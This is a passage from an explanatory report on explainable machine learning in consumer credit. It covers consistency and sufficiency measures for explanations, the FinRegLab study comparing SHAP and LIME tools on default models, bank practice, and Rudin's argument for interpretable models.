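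Later proofs connect the two kinds of stability. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, show that models whose output changes smoothly allow more stable explanations. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) limits how much an explanation can change when the input changes, both for a variant of LIME and for SmoothGrad, which averages a model's gradients over noisy copies of the input. The change in the explanation is at most the change in the input times the model's steepest gradient, divided by twice the amount of noise. More noise therefore makes the explanation more stable, but also averages over a wider neighbourhood, which may hide what the model does with the applicant's own figures.

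Researchers still regularly use tests of this kind. *EXCODER* (2026) adopted Nauta and colleagues' continuity test for explanations of time series, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) used a related measure, maximum sensitivity, for images. However, stability alone is easy to achieve, since a lender could get a perfect ratio of zero by giving every applicant the same explanation, such as "we assessed your finances."

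### Consistency across cases

Dasgupta and colleagues start from the explanation and ask what happened to everyone who received it. Write f(x) for the decision on case x, e(x) for its explanation, and μ for the distribution of cases that arise in practice. The local consistency of a case is the probability that another case with the same explanation gets the same decision:

$$m^c(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x')=e(x)\bigr)$$

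Suppose the lender tells every applicant, successful or not, which factor weighed most. It gives ten applicants the explanation "debt above 40% of income" and refuses eight of them. Local consistency is 0.8 for each refused applicant and 0.2 for each of the two who got the loan. The average over the group is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Global consistency is the average of local consistency over all cases and all explanations.

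The measure can also be read as the accuracy of a decoder, someone who sees only the explanation and has to guess the decision. A decoder who guesses "refused" for a random 80 per cent of the ten will be right 68 per cent of the time on average, which is the group's consistency. A decoder who always guesses "refused" will be right 80 per cent of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the first decoder's error rate is always between one and two times the second's. Here the error rates are 32 and 20 per cent.

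A high consistency score can reflect how common one decision is. The toy model refuses one applicant in sixteen, so the sentence "we assessed your finances", given to every applicant, would have a global consistency of (15/16)² + (1/16)², or 0.88. A lender that reports a consistency of 0.90 should also report what an uninformative explanation would score.

### Sufficiency

An explanation can also be true of people who did not receive it. Sufficiency counts them too:

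$$m^s(x)=\Pr_{x'\sim\mu}\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x)\text{ applies to }x'\bigr)$$

Suppose 20 applicants have debts above 40 per cent of their income. They are the ten whose letters said so and ten others whose letters gave a different factor. The lender refuses 12 of the 20, so sufficiency for a refused applicant is 0.6, compared with a consistency of 0.8.

The gap between consistency and sufficiency can be much larger. If the lender in the toy model gives the reason "your debt is above £12,000" only to people it refuses, consistency is 1, because nobody who got a loan received that reason. Sufficiency is only 0.25, because three out of four applicants with debt above £12,000 got loans.

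Measuring sufficiency requires knowing whether a reason applies to a given case, and a list of feature scores does not show this.

### How the common methods score

For a decision tree that imitates a model, the explanation is the path from the root to a leaf, as in "income below £45,000 and debt above £12,000". Everyone to whom the path applies also receives it as their explanation, so consistency and sufficiency are equal. Both depend on the Gini index of each leaf, which is the probability that two randomly chosen cases in the leaf get different predictions from the model:

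$$m^c=m^s=1-\sum_{\pi}\mu(C_\pi)\,\mathrm{Gini}(\pi)$$

Here C_π is the set of cases in leaf π, and μ(C_π) is its share of all cases. A leaf with eight refusals and two approvals has a Gini index of 0.32. If it holds a tenth of all applicants and every other leaf contains only refusals or only approvals, both measures are 1 − 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.968. Many programs that build decision trees choose splits to lower the Gini index, so fitting a tree to a model's predictions in the usual way also raises its consistency. If the tree is the model, both measures are exactly 1.

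For anchors, local sufficiency is the rule's precision, and global sufficiency is the average precision. Consistency is different because it depends on which applicable rule the method gives for each case. Highlighted words in a text work the same way.

LIME is not perfectly consistent. It groups incomes into ranges, and two applicants can be identical after this step even though the model refuses only one of them. Dasgupta and colleagues construct another example, a model with two features that predicts one class when the features have the same sign and the other class when the signs differ. The points (2.5, 0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5) so get different predictions, but LIME gives them the same explanation, with a score of 0.44 for the second feature and zero for the first, because a linear formula cannot represent an effect that depends on the other feature's sign.

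SHAP is perfectly consistent because it is additive. An applicant's scores and a baseline shared by everyone add up to the estimated risk, so two applicants with identical scores must have the same estimated risk and get the same decision. A letter that copied out the whole application form would also be perfectly consistent, because applicants with identical forms get the same decision. SHAP's guarantee covers only the complete list of exact scores, and in a model with many features, two applicants will hardly ever have identical lists. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the guarantee about how the lender treats different people.

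Gradient-based explanations show how quickly the output changes with each feature, but not the constant the output starts from. In a linear risk model, every applicant has the same gradient, so refused and accepted applicants get the same explanation. The explanation becomes consistent only if the method also reports the constant.

A nearest-neighbour explanation shows an applicant the closest case from a fixed collection. Consistency is the extent to which applicants who see the same example get the same decision. Sufficiency depends on when an example applies to someone. If it applies only when it is the nearest in the collection, nobody can check whether it applies without having the collection. If it applies to everyone within a set distance, it works like a rule with a clear boundary.

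Dasgupta and colleagues treat counterfactuals similarly. If the nearest approved case is the one with an income of £45,000, the lender must refuse everyone closer to the applicant than that case, and an auditor can check whether it does.

### Estimating the measures from a sample

An auditor who cannot see how the explanations are made has to estimate the measures from past cases. For n sampled cases, Dasgupta and colleagues use

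$$\widehat M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1(N_i>1)\,\frac{S_i-1}{N_i-1}$$

For consistency, N_i is the number of sampled cases that share case i's explanation, and S_i is the number of those with the same decision. For sufficiency, N_i counts the cases to which case i's explanation applies. The formula subtracts 1 because every case agrees with itself. If the ten applicants above are a sample from a larger population, each refused applicant contributes 7/9 and each approved one 1/9, so the estimate is 0.64 instead of 0.68.

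A case whose explanation appears only once contributes zero, which pulls the estimate down. The mean squared error of the estimate is at most

$$\frac4n+\Bigl(\sum_\pi p(\pi)\,e^{-(n-1)q(\pi)}\Bigr)^2$$

where p(π) is the share of cases that receive explanation π, and q(π) is the share that count towards its N. The first term covers chance variation, and the second covers explanations too rare to judge. With 64 equally common explanations, about 400 cases bring this limit down to 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. With 2,048 equally common explanations, it takes about 4,800.

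An experiment with decision trees shows the same pattern. Dasgupta and colleagues used each tree as both the model and its explanation, so the true value was 1. The estimate was accurate with very few cases for a tree with 64 leaves, but needed 4,300 cases to reach even 0.9 for a tree with 2,048 leaves.

An auditor cannot measure consistency from a sample in which no explanation recurs, however large the sample is. Suppose two lenders each have an unlimited number of possible applicants and approve half of them. The first gives every applicant a unique reason, so its consistency is 1. The second pairs each refused applicant with an approved one and gives both the same reason, so its consistency is 0.5. A finite random sample will almost surely never include both members of a pair, so the files from the two lenders can look exactly the same, and no calculation can tell them apart.

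### Experiments on text and tables

To see whether the estimates rank explanations sensibly, Dasgupta and colleagues trained a linear model to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They then compared four ways of highlighting words, using samples of 1,000 reviews:

| Highlighted words | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
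| An anchor | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Every word | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first three rank as expected, but the estimates depend on both how consistent the explanations are and how often they repeat. A word that explains only one review counts as zero even if it describes the model correctly. The last row shows the extreme case, where highlighting the whole review is perfectly consistent by definition but the estimate is zero because no two explanations match.

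The same happened with SHAP on six datasets, where the models were gradient-boosted trees. With exact scores, the estimates lay between 0.00 and 0.03, although the true value is 1. Dasgupta and colleagues then simplified the scores so that more cases would share an explanation:

| Dataset | Exact scores | Rounded down to one decimal | Signs only | Signs of the five largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
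| Adult (income above $50,000) | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Bank marketing | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Covtype (forest types) | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Heart disease | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Avila (manuscript copyists) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Chess endgames | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

No simplification was best in every case. Simplifying SHAP scores also produces a different explanation, which lacks SHAP's guarantee. Suppose one applicant has scores of 0.02 and 0.12 and another has 0.08 and 0.18. With a baseline of 0.30, their risks are 0.44 and 0.56, so the lender approves the first and refuses the second. Rounded down to one decimal, both applicants' scores are 0.0 and 0.1, even though the decisions differ. Since people usually see rounded scores or a few leading reasons, the consistency of the simplified version matters more to them than the guarantee for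 the exact scores.

With anchors, a stricter rule makes checking harder. For a 38-year-old farm or fishery worker in the Adult dataset, which uses US census data, the model predicted an income of at most $50,000. With a precision threshold of 0.5, the method gave the same anchor to 2,364 people in the test data, and the model made the same prediction for all of them. The anchor applied to 7,438 people, of whom 7,049 got that prediction, so sufficiency was 0.95. Raising the threshold to 0.95 increased sufficiency to 0.98, but only 53 people shared the new anchor. It also included a limit on the person's statistical weight in the census sample, which hardly anyone would accept as a reason for a low income.

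The scores also depend on which people the data covers. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult data into two groups with different shares of high earners, the most consistent of four methods was anchors in one group (0.93) and rounded SHAP scores in the other (0.89). A lender that starts serving a new kind of customer would therefore have to measure consistency again.

### Later use and criticism

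Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes both measures but changes them in practice. Its consistency test requires a function that simplifies the scores, and the result depends heavily on which function is used. The documentation also lists lower consistency values as better, although higher values are better under the original definition. For sufficiency, Quantus counts an explanation as applying to another case if the two cases' explanations are similar enough. This loses the main point of the measure, because in the example of the 20 applicants, the ten with high debts whose letters gave a different factor might no longer count.

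*DISCRET* (Wu, Keoliya and colleagues, 2024) builds consistency into a model that estimates how much a treatment would help a patient. The model first generates a rule that describes the patient, then finds past patients who satisfy the rule and calculates the estimate from them. Two patients with the same rule therefore always get the same estimate. The design does not guarantee sufficiency, the stronger requirement that a rule hold for every patient it describes, because a patient who satisfies one rule may receive another rule and a different estimate.

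A more basic objection is that an explanation can reveal a model's decision without describing how the model reached it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines a method in which one network selects the important pixels of a handwritten digit and a second network identifies the digit from those pixels. Given a single pixel, the second network was right 96 per cent of the time. One pixel shows too little of a digit to identify it, but the first network had already recognised the digit and encoded the answer in the position of the pixel it selected.

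A lender could do the same by giving "income" as the reason to everyone it refuses and "employment" to everyone it approves. Consistency would be 1 even if the model used neither feature. Jethani and colleagues proposed a test for such codes, based on a network that learns from randomly chosen features and so cannot learn the code. But *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports explanations for film reviews that pass this test even though they were constructed using only the model's predicted labels.

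Nauta and colleagues note that an explanation can match a model's outputs without matching its reasoning, as Rudin's rule about race does. Consistency and sufficiency depend only on explanations and decisions, so a high value of either does not show that the model used the stated reason. A low true value shows that the reason leaves out something that affects the decision. Dasgupta and colleagues call consistency and sufficiency measures of faithfulness, but it is safer to treat them as minimum requirements.

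Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, object that the framework compares only cases with identical explanations. That is true of consistency but not of sufficiency. They define a local explanation as a region around a case and a simple rule that should match the model in that region, and they measure how often the rule and the model disagree. For an anchor, this disagreement rate is one minus its local sufficiency. SHAP falls outside their definition because its scores don't specify a region.

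They prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows as the smallest region's share of cases shrinks, roughly in inverse proportion. If a reason covers one applicant in 10,000, the auditor needs tens of thousands of cases or more. With many features, regions can be far smaller. In an artificial example with d features, any linear explanation for certain cases either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 20 features, that upper limit is less than one case in a billion.

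Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that applicants who pool their letters cannot verify explanations of this kind, and that an auditor needs access to the model itself. They are more optimistic about anchors for tables with few features. The Austrian expert in the Dun & Bradstreet case proposed such a check when asking the agency to disclose other people's scores. The check could work only if enough of those people fell into the same ranges as the customer.

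## The view that well-tested explanation tools can meet the demands

A lender can run its own model on as many past or invented applicants as it likes to check its explanations, while an auditor who sees only the lender's letters may have no way to check them. Some economists, banks and software companies think this ability to test the model is enough to make explanations dependable. They think a lender should keep its most accurate model, choose a post-hoc tool for a specific purpose, such as naming the reasons for a refusal, and test the tool against benchmarks before relying on it.

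*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022) treats transparency in consumer lending as a means to other ends, such as preventing discrimination and informing consumers. On this account, nobody needs a complete description of the model. A refused applicant needs the main reasons for the decision, while a compliance officer needs to know what drives the differences between racial groups, and the two tasks may call for different tools.

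Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, make the argument mathematically. They consider a lender with a complex model and a regulator who can learn only a limited amount about it. They show that allowing only models simple enough to be fully transparent is wasteful, as long as the lender's aims are not too far from the regulator's and the best model is complex enough. They also show that a tool designed to lose as little information as possible is usually a poor choice for an audit, because it describes the model's average behaviour. A tool aimed at a particular concern, such as racial disparities, does better.

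Companies that sell explanation tools also criticize interpretable models. Zest AI's *Model Explainability Reexplained* (2025) describes some interpretable models as less accurate and still hard to understand without a computer. Zest AI sells lending software based on Shapley values, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

### The credit study

The main evidence comes from a study by FinRegLab, a US non-profit that researches financial technology, and two Stanford economists. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) reports the final results. Seven companies took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The researchers also included open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

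All the tools had to explain the same models, which estimated credit card applicants' risk of serious default within two years. The researchers had records from one of the three nationwide US credit bureaus on more than 600,000 people who had applied for a card in late 2011 or early 2012. They trained the models on about half of these records and kept the rest for testing.

| Model | Features | AUC |
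|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 652 | 0.871 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who defaulted than to one who did not, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Blattner and Spiess call the two models with 44 features "simple" and the two with 652 "complex".

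Simplicity may reduce accuracy by less than the large gap in the table suggests. Four of the companies also built their own models, six in all. One of these used only 20 features and a method designed to be easier to interpret. The least accurate of the six had an AUC of 0.844, so the 20-feature model's AUC was at most 0.027 below that of the boosted trees.

To test the refusal reasons, the researchers randomly drew 3,000 applicants from those whose risk the boosted trees estimated at above 10 per cent, the study's cutoff for refusal. Each tool had to list four features as the reasons for each refusal, because US notices rarely give more than four. Tools from five companies and four open-source versions produced nine sets of reasons, six based on SHAP and three on LIME.

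Four of the SHAP tools ranked features by their raw scores and so picked those that had raised the risk most. The other two ranked them by absolute size, ignoring whether a feature had raised or lowered the risk. Suppose a long, clean credit record lowers an applicant's risk by 0.20 and high debt raises it by 0.15. Ranking by absolute size would list the clean record as the first reason for the refusal.

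Blattner and Spiess judged the tools by fidelity (their word for faithfulness), consistency and usability. They define consistency as agreement between tools on one model, or between one tool's reasons for different models. Usability, in their sense, is whether the output helps an applicant get approved within a year.

### Two tests of faithfulness

Nobody knows the true reasons why a model with 652 features refuses someone. Blattner and Spiess therefore asked whether the reasons a tool gave did better than features chosen at random.

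Their nearest-neighbour test takes a refused applicant and finds the other applicant with the closest values on the four named features. If those features account for the refusal, the model should refuse the neighbour too. This is a rough check of sufficiency. Because it accepts close matches, it works even when no two applicants share exactly the same reasons.

Their perturbation test changes the four features the tool picked and records how far the estimated risk falls. Most features are numeric, and the test shifts each of these by one standard deviation in the direction that should lower the risk, keeping the value within the range found in the data. If the tool has picked important features, the risk should fall more than it does when the test changes four random features in the same way.

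For the two complex models, the average results were:

| Source of the four reasons | Neighbours accepted | Change in estimated risk | Refused applicants who moved below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw SHAP scores | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Random features | 33% | 0 points | 2% |

The benchmark was neighbours matched on random features. The model accepted a third of them, so even meaningless reasons would look right about two thirds of the time. LIME did little better, and one LIME tool did worse, with 42 per cent of neighbours accepted. All four raw SHAP tools did far better, with 3 to 6 per cent accepted. The two tools that ranked SHAP scores by absolute size averaged about 19 per cent, so a lender could choose a good method and still get poor reasons by ranking the scores wrongly. The open-source versions did about as well as the companies' tools.

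The perturbation results are much less impressive. Even with the best tool, changing all four reasons moved only 15 per cent of the refused applicants below the cutoff. Some started far above it, and the test allowed only changes within the range of the data. Blattner and Spiess also point out that a single feature has little effect in a model with hundreds.

This is also why the same reasons can do well on one test and poorly on the other. Two people who match on payments 30 days late will often be similar on payments 60 and 90 days late, so a neighbour resembles the applicant in many ways not covered by the four reasons. The perturbation test changes the named features and leaves all the related ones unchanged. A low share of accepted neighbours therefore shows that the model usually refuses people who match on the four features, but not that it relies mainly on those features.

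A feature could pass the neighbour test merely because it is correlated with one that matters. To check for this, Blattner and Spiess also changed the four features most closely correlated with the named ones. The features named by the raw SHAP tools always had a larger effect than their correlates, but those named by LIME had a larger effect only slightly more than half the time.

LIME did better on the logistic regression. The model accepted 18 per cent of LIME's neighbours, compared with 9 per cent for raw SHAP and 27 per cent for random features. Changing LIME's reasons moved 16 per cent of applicants below the cutoff, compared with 9 per cent for raw SHAP. This fits Garreau and von Luxburg's proof that LIME's scores are proportional to the coefficients of a linear model. A lender that tested its tool only on a simple model could therefore choose one that fails on the complex model it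 uses.

### What the applicant could change

The researchers also asked the companies for changes that might get each of the 3,000 applicants approved within a year, ideally no more than four changes per person. The companies knew which features could change in that time and how much they usually change. Some started from the features with the highest SHAP scores and tried different values. Others used search procedures similar to those for counterfactuals, and one looked for a group of approved applicants whom the refused person could most easily come to resemble.

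| Model | Average number of changes | Applicants accepted after the changes | Changes larger than any in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

For the boosted trees, the most successful tool got 98 per cent of applicants accepted, but it changed an average of 235 features per applicant, too many to list in a letter. The least successful changed four and got 7 per cent accepted. Advice for simple models could also be unrealistic, even when it was short. One tool got every applicant accepted by the logistic regression with four changes each, but about half of those changes were larger than any that real people had made in a year.

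The advice also overlapped little with the reasons for refusal. For the boosted trees, a company's reasons and its advice typically had one feature in common, and for 37 per cent of applicants they had none. For 88 per cent of applicants, the advice from two different companies had no features in common.

Blattner and Spiess do not regard this as an argument against complex models, because good advice requires knowledge of cause and effect whatever the model. Features affect one another in ways that credit records alone do not show. For example, an applicant told to pay down credit cards might take out a personal loan to do so, which could cancel much of the benefit.

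That is a fair point, but the tools still found a way to approval far more often for the simple models. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers chose the applicants. The boosted trees had refused all 3,000, but the logistic regression may already have put some of them below the cutoff. Even so, advice is these tools' weakest output for complex models. US law does not require such advice, but giving it could help a lender satisfy the GDPR.

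### When agreement between tools matters

Blattner and Spiess then counted how many of the four reasons two tools had in common for the same applicant and model:

| Pair of tools | Logistic regression | Complex models |
|---|---|---|
| Both raw SHAP | 2.38 | 1.79 |
| Both LIME | 1.14 | 0.31 |
| All pairs | 1.76 | 0.74 |

They argue that agreement between tools is not always desirable, since a good tool should disagree with one that picks features at random. Agreement is useful only between tools already known to be faithful, meaning that they can identify the features that matter to a model. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a policy summary of the study, therefore puts faithfulness first.

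Blattner and Spiess make a similar argument about comparisons between models. The raw SHAP reasons for the two complex models overlapped by only 30 per cent. This would be a problem for an analyst who wants to learn what causes people to default, since good models should then identify the same facts. But a refused applicant wants to know why this model refused them, and faithful reasons can differ between models, as they can after a model is retrained.

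This argument accounts for the disagreement between SHAP and LIME, but not for the disagreement between two raw SHAP tools. Both did well on the tests and rank features by the same kind of score, yet they shared fewer than half of their reasons for the complex models. An applicant could get quite different letters about the same refusal depending on which of the two tools the lender used, and the lender would have good grounds to approve either. Blattner and Spiess attribute most of the disagreement between the two tools to closely related features.

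### Grouping features into broader reasons

A simple model might have one feature for missed mortgage payments, while a complex model has separate ones for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Two tools could both identify mortgage payments as the problem and still name different features. Many lenders already combine related features into broader "reason codes" to make their letters easier to read, and this could also make the reasons more consistent.

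Suppose a more complex version of the lender's model gives the refused applicant these SHAP scores:

- credit card balance: 0.07
- mortgage payments 30 days late: 0.05
- mortgage payments 60 days late: 0.04
- mortgage payments 90 days late: 0.04

The credit card balance is the leading reason when the lender ranks each feature separately. If the lender adds up the scores of the three late-payment features, "mortgage delinquency" comes first with 0.13. Another tool might divide the 0.13 differently among the three features, but the letter would stay the same.

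Blattner and Spiess tried three ways of grouping the features. The first used 14 kinds of information, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, and the second used four categories of loan product, such as mortgages and credit cards. The third combined the two into 56 categories. The table gives the results for pairs of raw SHAP tools on the complex models. Its last column is a simple calculation of how many reasons two tools would share by chance if every category were equally common.

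| Grouping | Reasons shared, out of 4 | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None (652 features) | 1.79 | 0.02 |
| 56 categories | 2.13 | 0.3 |
| 14 categories | 2.25 | 0.9 |
| 4 categories | 3.10 | 2.2 |

Blattner and Spiess conclude that grouping and correlations resolve most of the disagreement among the faithful tools. For grouping, only the results with the four broadest categories support this. Without grouping, two tools differed on an average of 2.21 of their four reasons. Grouping into 14 categories removed about a fifth of that difference, and grouping into 56 removed less. Their example of a useful group, "mortgage delinquency", is the kind of category found among the 56. A letter that gave only a broad category such as "mortgage" or "credit card" as the reason would tell the applicant very little.

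Chance would also produce much of the improvement, because tools that choose from fewer categories agree more often regardless of how they choose. The tools covered 44 per cent of the distance from chance to full agreement without grouping, and between 43 and 51 per cent with it. Chance agreement is even more likely in practice, because real categories are not equally common. One of the published figures for the four broad categories must also be wrong. The average for all 36 pairs of tools is 3.51, which would be possible only if a SHAP tool and a LIME tool shared, on average, more than four reasons out of four.

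The correlations offer some further support. Blattner and Spiess compared the reasons that two tools put in the same position on their lists. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average correlation for raw SHAP tools on the complex models was 45, against 17 for random pairs of features and 13 for LIME. But some of the SHAP correlation probably comes from positions where both tools named the same feature, since a feature is perfectly correlated with itself.

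More modestly, grouping can let a lender move to a complex model without creating much more disagreement than a simple model would have produced with ungrouped reasons. With 14 categories, the tools agreed about as often on the complex models (2.25) as on the logistic regression without grouping (2.38).

Broader reasons leave out detail that may have decided the case. In an example from FinRegLab's summary, a model learns that late mortgage payments signal much more risk on a balance of $200,000 than on one of $50,000. A letter that lists "mortgage delinquency", or even lists delinquency and balance separately, doesn't show that the combination mattered. Explaining the combination could also mislead the applicant, who might hurry to pay down the mortgage and fall behind on other loans.

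### What the study could not test

Because the true reasons are unknown, Blattner and Spiess can show that some tools do better than others and better than chance, but not that the four features a tool named were the most important. Their results are also averages, so a lender whose tool has a 4 per cent share of accepted neighbours knows that about one set of reasons in 25 fits someone the model would accept, but not which applicants are affected.

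The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of certain features from the companies, so nobody could turn the features into the reasons applicants would read in a real letter. The study also did not test whether consumers understood the reasons, so it cannot confirm the plausible claim that broader reasons are easier to understand. Its usability results concern only what would change the model's decision.

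The models were also less refined than the ones lenders use. Blattner and Spiess did not assess the value of models that need no separate explanation. They kept the companies' results anonymous, so a lender cannot look up which product did well and has to run the tests itself. The study's funders included JPMorgan Chase and a centre run by Mastercard.

### Use by banks

Large US banks now work in much the way this view recommends. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes their practices. It came out of a working group that FinRegLab co-chaired under a programme of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Participating banks do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

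A lender that follows the framework first chooses a comparison group of applicants, a way to group features, and an explanation method that suits its model. It then produces trial notices for sample applicants, checks whether the reasons are accurate and specific, and has compliance or legal staff review the results before any real applicant gets a notice.

For boosted trees, lenders often use a version of SHAP made for trees. For neural networks, they tend to use Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference applicant to the real one. SHAP software often compares an applicant with a random sample by default, but many lenders use approved applicants instead, because they have to explain in the letter why this person was not approved. Some lenders have begun to use Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that divides the credit first among groups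 of related features and then within each group.

In the framework, FinRegLab says lenders should not use proxy models for refusal notices. In this older practice, a lender fits a second, simpler model to the predictions of the first and explains the simpler one instead. FinRegLab's reason is that proxy models cannot accurately measure how much each feature matters in the original model. Its example is a single linear model fitted to all the predictions, but LIME does something similar with predictions near each case.

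Banks differ on how much to group features. The framework warns that correlation alone does not justify grouping two features, and that careless grouping can hide how the model works. It also treats some variation between good tools as normal. Once a model is in use, some lenders check whether similar applicants get the same reasons for similar refusals, which is close to what Tonekaboni and colleagues wanted for patients.

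This shows that banks have adopted the approach, but it doesn't independently confirm the study's results, since FinRegLab was behind both. Regulators have not settled which tests are good enough, so for now a lender chooses both the tool and the test it has to pass. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders to validate the accuracy of their explanation methods but didn't say how. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that a new circular in May 2026 again held lenders with complex models responsible for giving specific, accurate reasons.

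## The view that explanations should be rules that hold for every case

Even a well-tested explanation tool will give some refused applicants reasons that also fit people who got the loan. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks this is unacceptable when a decision can change someone's life. She argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models for such decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes, which are models that are too complicated to follow or that a company keeps secret. Rudin and several colleagues have also developed a method that gives each applicant a reason shared only by people on record who got the same decision. It works with any model, but they mainly see it as a way to summarise interpretable ones.

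### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin's main argument is that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box in every case, a lender could use the explanation as its model and would not need the black box. If an explanation is wrong for 10 per cent of applicants, those who cannot tell whether they are in that group have little reason to trust it.

A correct explanation can also leave out too much. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that influenced a neural network's answer. Rudin shows two maps for the same picture of an animal, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical. The maps show which pixels mattered but not how those pixels led to either answer.

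Rudin also objects that black boxes cause problems for the people who have to work with them. Many US courts use COMPAS, a secret scoring system that estimates whether someone will be arrested again. It ignores how serious the current crime is, and a judge who doesn't know this may fail to correct for the omission. COMPAS also needs more than 130 facts about each person. If staff enter a random 1 per cent of these wrongly, nearly three in four people will have at least one error in their file.

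As an alternative, Rudin presents a complete model that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County in Florida, the model's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. Each of the three rules is also a reason without exceptions, because anyone who fits it gets the same prediction.

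However, COMPAS is a weak benchmark because experts designed it by hand. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, people could probably follow it if the company published it. The comparison is therefore better evidence against secrecy than against complexity, although Rudin also cites studies in which standard and interpretable machine learning methods predicted new arrests about equally well.

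The argument that explanations must be wrong applies to explanations that try to imitate the whole model, not to a true statement about one decision. "If you had earned £45,000, we would have offered you the loan" leaves out nearly everything about the model, but the lender can confirm it by running the model once. Blattner and colleagues similarly say that an applicant needs the main reasons, not a full description. Rudin replies that counterfactuals are not enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change may differ from person to person and partly because they don't help anyone combine the model's output with facts the model didn't have.

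Another reply is that interpretable models may not be easier to explain. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy problems that found interpretable models had no inherent advantage in explainability. Only experiments with readers can show whether they understand a simple model.

### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

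Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She writes that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on tabular data with meaningful features. Many researchers disagree. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still describes a general trend for more accurate models to be less interpretable.

Rudin's side has good evidence from credit. In 2018 the US credit-scoring company FICO challenged researchers to explain predictions of loan risk. It supplied records of about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for credit secured on their homes, with 23 features each. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe the model that Rudin's team built, which works in three steps:

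1. It divides each feature into ranges and gives each range a number of points. One feature is the "external risk estimate", a score from an outside source on which higher is better. A value below 64 adds 1.799 points of risk, and a value of 81 or more subtracts 1.094.
2. It sorts the features into ten groups, such as late payments or length of credit history. It adds up the points in each group and converts the total into a risk of default.
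3. It weights and adds the ten risks, then converts the result into the final risk.

The team also required certain features to push the risk in one direction only, so that a better external risk estimate can never count against an applicant. The model did at least as well as the black boxes:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin's team's model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 73.2% | 0.800 |
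| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Best of several neural networks | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Decision tree | 71.2% | 0.771 |

The differences between the first four are too small to matter, since each model's accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test runs. How the data was prepared made more difference. All the models in the table used features already divided into ranges, and XGBoost reached only 70.9 per cent with the original features.

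This fits Rudin's experience of predicting electrical failures in New York City. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. Her team gained more by reading the models, then finding and correcting mistakes in the data. Rudin therefore objects to comparisons that give every algorithm the same fixed dataset, because they leave out the stage where an interpretable model helps most. But on the FICO data, the black boxes gained from the better features too.

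The FICO data are also small, with few features. Blattner and Spiess's study had 652 features, and its boosted trees were clearly more accurate than a logistic regression that used 44. However, one company's interpretable model with 20 features came fairly close to the boosted trees.

Broader comparisons do show a gap. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods for tabular data by Elo, the rating system used in chess. The explainable boosting machine, which mostly adds up a separate curve for each feature so that people can see each effect, scored 1292. LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, scored 1532. A 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss (*TabPFN-3*, 2026), so LightGBM's 240-point lead means it should do better on about four datasets in five. Elo does not measure the size of the difference in error. On average, switching to the best method for each dataset would have cut the explainable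 boosting machine's error by 14.4 per cent and LightGBM's by 8.3 per cent.

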